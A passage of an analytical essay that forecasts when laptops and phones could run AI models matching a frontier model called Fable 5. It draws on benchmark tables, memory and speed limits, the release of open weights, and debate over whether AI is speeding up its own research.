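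Pateder's forecast falls between the fast and middle cases. For a 16 GB laptop with 10 GB free to reach Fable 5's level by early 2029, the model size needed for that level would have to halve about every 5 months if Fable 5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, or every 3.5 months if it has 10 trillion.

Anthropic released the newer Fable 5.2 in November 2026. If it is the same size as Fable 5, its dates would be about five months later than these.

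### Do these dates fit past progress?

The table below uses Epoch AI's index to test the halving times on models whose sizes are known or widely reported. Each row pairs a large model with the first listed model of 35 billion parameters or fewer to match its score.

| Large model | Score | Small model | Score | Months apart | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (reportedly 1.8 trillion) | 126 | Phi-4 (15 billion) | 131 | 21 | 3.0 months |
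| Llama 3.1 405B | 129 | Phi-4 (15 billion) | 131 | 5 | 1.0 month |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 140 | Qwen3.5 (35 billion) | 144 | 13 | 3.1 months |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | 141 | Qwen3.5 (35 billion) | 144 | 7 | 1.5 months |

Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2 were some way behind the frontier when they came out, so they were probably much larger than their abilities required. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were at or near the frontier, and their halving times are close to the fast case.

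A projection from scores alone, which doesn't require guessing Fable 5's size, gives similar dates. Fable 5 scores 162. In April 2026, the best model of about 35 billion parameters on the list, a version of Qwen3.6, scored 145. Frontier models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and Google's Gemma models of about 30 billion parameters have gained 11. At those rates, a model of about 35 billion parameters would reach 162 between July and November 2027. A model for a 128 GB laptop would reach it in early spring 2027, starting from DeepSeek's V4 Flash, though the compression needed to fit the model on the laptop would delay this a little.

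The investor Tunguz found that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which can run on a phone, matched GPT-4o on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, 23 months after GPT-4o came out. The same delay would bring Fable 5's level to phones in May 2028, which agrees with the fast case. Tunguz calls this a 450-fold compression, which seems to assume that GPT-4o had about 1.8 trillion parameters. With Erdil's estimate of 200 billion, the compression would be about 50-fold, or a halving of model size every four months.

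So the fast case is the best guide to when a small model will match Fable 5's scores on popular tests, but a poor guide to when one will match everything else Fable 5 can do. Developers of small models train for these tests, the index scores are uncertain by several points, and HumanEval covers only a tiny part of a programmer's work. The middle and slow cases are more realistic for long or unfamiliar tasks.

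### The limit set by facts

The formula fails for factual knowledge, because models have not been learning to store facts in fewer parameters, so only growth in memory helps. A 32 GB laptop's memory would have to double five times to hold as many facts as a 1.5-trillion-parameter model could, and a phone's would have to double seven times. With memory doubling every six years, that would take about 30 years for the laptop and 42 for the phone.

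The problem is smaller than those numbers suggest, because a frontier model may not store as much knowledge as it could, and few people need most of what it knows. A 24 GB model at 4 bits has 48 billion parameters, about seven times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li think are enough to store the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. It would still need to look up details about minor people, obscure software and rare diseases.

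A phone could also keep a mixture-of-experts model's experts in storage instead of memory, which could let it run a slow model with a lot of knowledge decades before it could run a fast one.

The same limit applies when a new small model overtakes an old large one. Osman uses Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-397B as an example of how quickly models shrink, but according to the written version of his talk, the larger model still does better in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

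### Fitting a model is easier than waiting for it

A model that fits in a device's memory can still be too slow for the work people want. Qwen3.8 27B writes about 110,000 tokens per task at its highest reasoning setting. Suppose a future model matches Fable 5, fills the 24 GB available on an ordinary laptop and needs as many tokens per task. If it were dense, it would write about 5 tokens per second and take more than six hours per task. On a phone, a 6 GB model would take about two hours if the phone stayed cool, but the phone would overheat.

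Those estimates are optimistic. Hugging Face reports that generation slows by 30 to 50 percent on recent high-end MacBooks once a conversation passes about 10,000 tokens.

Laptop memory bandwidth has been doubling about every five years, so faster memory would take about 15 years to cut six hours to 45 minutes.

Developers could get most of that improvement from sparser models, but these would need more memory or be less capable. In Hugging Face's comparison from May 2026, the dense Qwen3.6-27B takes 15 GB and scores 46 on Artificial Analysis' index. The sparse Qwen3.6 35B-A3B takes 19 GB and scores 43, but reads only about a ninth as many parameters per token. A sparse model as good as the dense one would have to be larger still. The dates above are therefore perhaps one halving time too early for long tasks on an ordinary laptop, but they need no adjustment for questions with short answers.

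### Will anyone release the models?

These dates also depend on someone making a suitable small model and releasing it for people to download. Most of the models people run at home come from Chinese companies and from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of them is obliged to keep releasing models.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines three ways China might handle a model as powerful as Mythos. A company could publish the parameters as usual. It could offer the model to other companies first, and to consumers only later and with limits. Or it could keep the model inside laboratories and government ministries, so that outsiders hear only rumours.

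Governments have a growing reason to want model weights kept secret. Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind closed ones on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, so governments would probably have little time to act if they decided to restrict open weights above some level of hacking ability.

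A halt would slow progress on personal devices but not stop it. People would keep the models they had already downloaded, and researchers could keep improving them. Phone makers could also still offer strong local models, because a company can put a model on its own devices without publishing it for general use. Users would have fewer models to choose from and would depend on a few companies for them. Osman worries more about money than about governments. He argues that open models will last only if businesses move the money they now spend on cloud subscriptions to hardware and local models.

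### Could AI speed up its own development?

All the dates so far assume that research continues at roughly its recent pace. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published data suggesting that research may be speeding up (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The data show the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It covers 13 models released since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Their loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

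If AI is doing more of the research, this pace could continue or increase. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation that would make this a one-off jump. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. When it succeeded, it could apply all the research accumulated in that time at once and use computing power that it hadn't been able to use before.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss although they came out nearly three years apart, which fits a long delay followed by a catch-up. He also mentions a suspicion that the graph's shape is a quirk of the measurement, but considers this unlikely. The test sample is small.

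Loss also doesn't reflect a large part of what makes recent models good. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), of Anthropic, likewise notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on that stage.

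Measures of what finished models can do haven't jumped in the same way. The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, which could explain why the loss data show a break and the index doesn't (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026, in Swedish).

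Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025, and some people credit AI coding agents. A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a blogger, notes that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic may have got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later.

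The evidence for a lasting acceleration is therefore suggestive but far from settled. If model size halved every 3 months from now on, instead of every 6, the dates would move closer. In the middle case, where Fable 5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, a 32 GB laptop could run a model that matches it in November 2027 instead of September 2028, and a phone could do so in spring 2028 instead of autumn 2029.

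Small models might not get the full benefit of methods that AI systems discover while working on the largest models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many methods that help in large training runs do little in small ones, or even make them less efficient. This matters less for the best small models, because their developers train them with a lot of computation.

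Better training data should help small models more than large ones, and automated researchers could speed up the search for it. But Patel and Han point out that the supply of text is limited, so progress from better data could stall if AI-generated text is a poor substitute.

### Could a device match the best models of the day?

Faster research doesn't by itself close the gap between personal devices and data centres, because it improves frontier models too. If everything in AI happened twice as fast, a phone that was 20 months behind the frontier would be 10 months behind, but the difference in ability would be the same.

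Google has released a Gemma model of roughly 30 billion parameters in each generation from Gemma 2 onwards, so the series shows how models of about that size have compared with the frontier so far. The table lists each one beside the highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index at the time.

| Date | Gemma model | Score | Best model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 122 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 8 |
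| March 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | 131 | o1 | 143 | 12 |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 142 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 159 | 16 |

Gemma improved a lot but fell further behind. It isn't always the best model of its size, but replacing Gemma 4 with the Qwen3.6 model released around the same time would only reduce the last gap to 14 points, which is still wider than the gap in 2024.

Spending is the main reason to expect a gap to persist between frontier models and those that run on personal devices. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold per year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This spending lets companies apply the same improvements to far larger models. The memory in a laptop grows about 12 percent per year.

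Comparing single answers understates the advantage of data centres, which can also run many copies of a model at once to try different approaches to a problem or divide up a large job. *VKUE* reports that a sparse model with 34.7 billion parameters generated 20 tokens per second on a laptop with an 8 GB graphics card. On a single data-centre chip, the same model generated 18,057 tokens per second across all users, about as much as 900 such laptops. These are the developer's own measurements, and the chip used specially tuned software, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. Even if a laptop had a model identical to the best one in a data centre, its owner could run only one copy at a time, while a company could run hundreds.

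The frontier is also further ahead than public comparisons suggest, because companies use their best models internally before they release them. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, its strongest public model.

Devices could plausibly catch up completely only if frontier progress stopped while small models kept improving. For that to happen, large models would have to hit a limit that more computing couldn't overcome, and current data show no sign of one.

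### When second best is good enough

People may stop caring about the gap between frontier models and the ones their own devices can run long before it closes. Pateder often asks Claude about cooking, fitness and cars, and didn't find Fable 5 noticeably better at these than earlier versions. Once a model can plan a good dinner, a smarter one adds little. Pateder argues that extra intelligence also stops helping at some point in jobs, though that point is much higher for a biologist than for someone entering data.

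Many people already use models that are behind the frontier. solresol notes that free chatbots often run on small models, and estimates that these are 6 to 9 months behind. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found in 2025 that models running on a good laptop can easily answer most of the questions people ask chatbots.

The weakness in this argument is that people's expectations also rise. Osman says that Mistral 7B, a small model that impressed people in 2023, can't do the work he now expects from a coding agent. People who liked it then would probably not accept it today.

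Some tasks also reward having a better model than one's rivals, however capable both models are. If attackers have this year's best model, last year's is of little help to a company defending its network. Investing and litigation are similar. For work like this, the capability that counts as "good enough" rises with the frontier. For recipes, translations, summaries and most everyday questions it mostly doesn't, and a high-memory laptop may already run a good enough model.

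### Dates by device

The first column of dates below shows when a model of GPT-3's size would fit in memory, based only on memory growth. The dates assume that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take 4 bits each and that system software needs no more memory than it does now. A model of Fable 5's size would take much longer to fit. Even if Fable 5 has only 1.5 trillion parameters, a high-memory laptop couldn't hold them at 4 bits each until about 2042 at the middle growth rate.

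The dates for test scores come from the fast case, adjusted for the measured lags and the projection from Epoch AI's index. The dates for long, unfamiliar work range from the middle case to the slow case for a 1.5-trillion-parameter Fable 5. If the model has closer to 10 trillion parameters and progress is slow, those dates could be two or three years later. None of the dates in either group applies to obscure facts.

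| Device | Model of GPT-3's size | Fable 5's test scores | Fable 5's ability at long, unfamiliar work | Best models of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 128 GB | Possible now | 2027 | Late 2027 to early 2029 | No date; now 4–12 months behind |
| Laptop, 32 GB | 2033–2043 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Late 2028 to late 2030 | No date; now 10–18 months behind |
| Flagship phone | 2038–2057 | Early 2028 to early 2029 | Autumn 2029 to late 2032 | No date; now 18–24 months behind |
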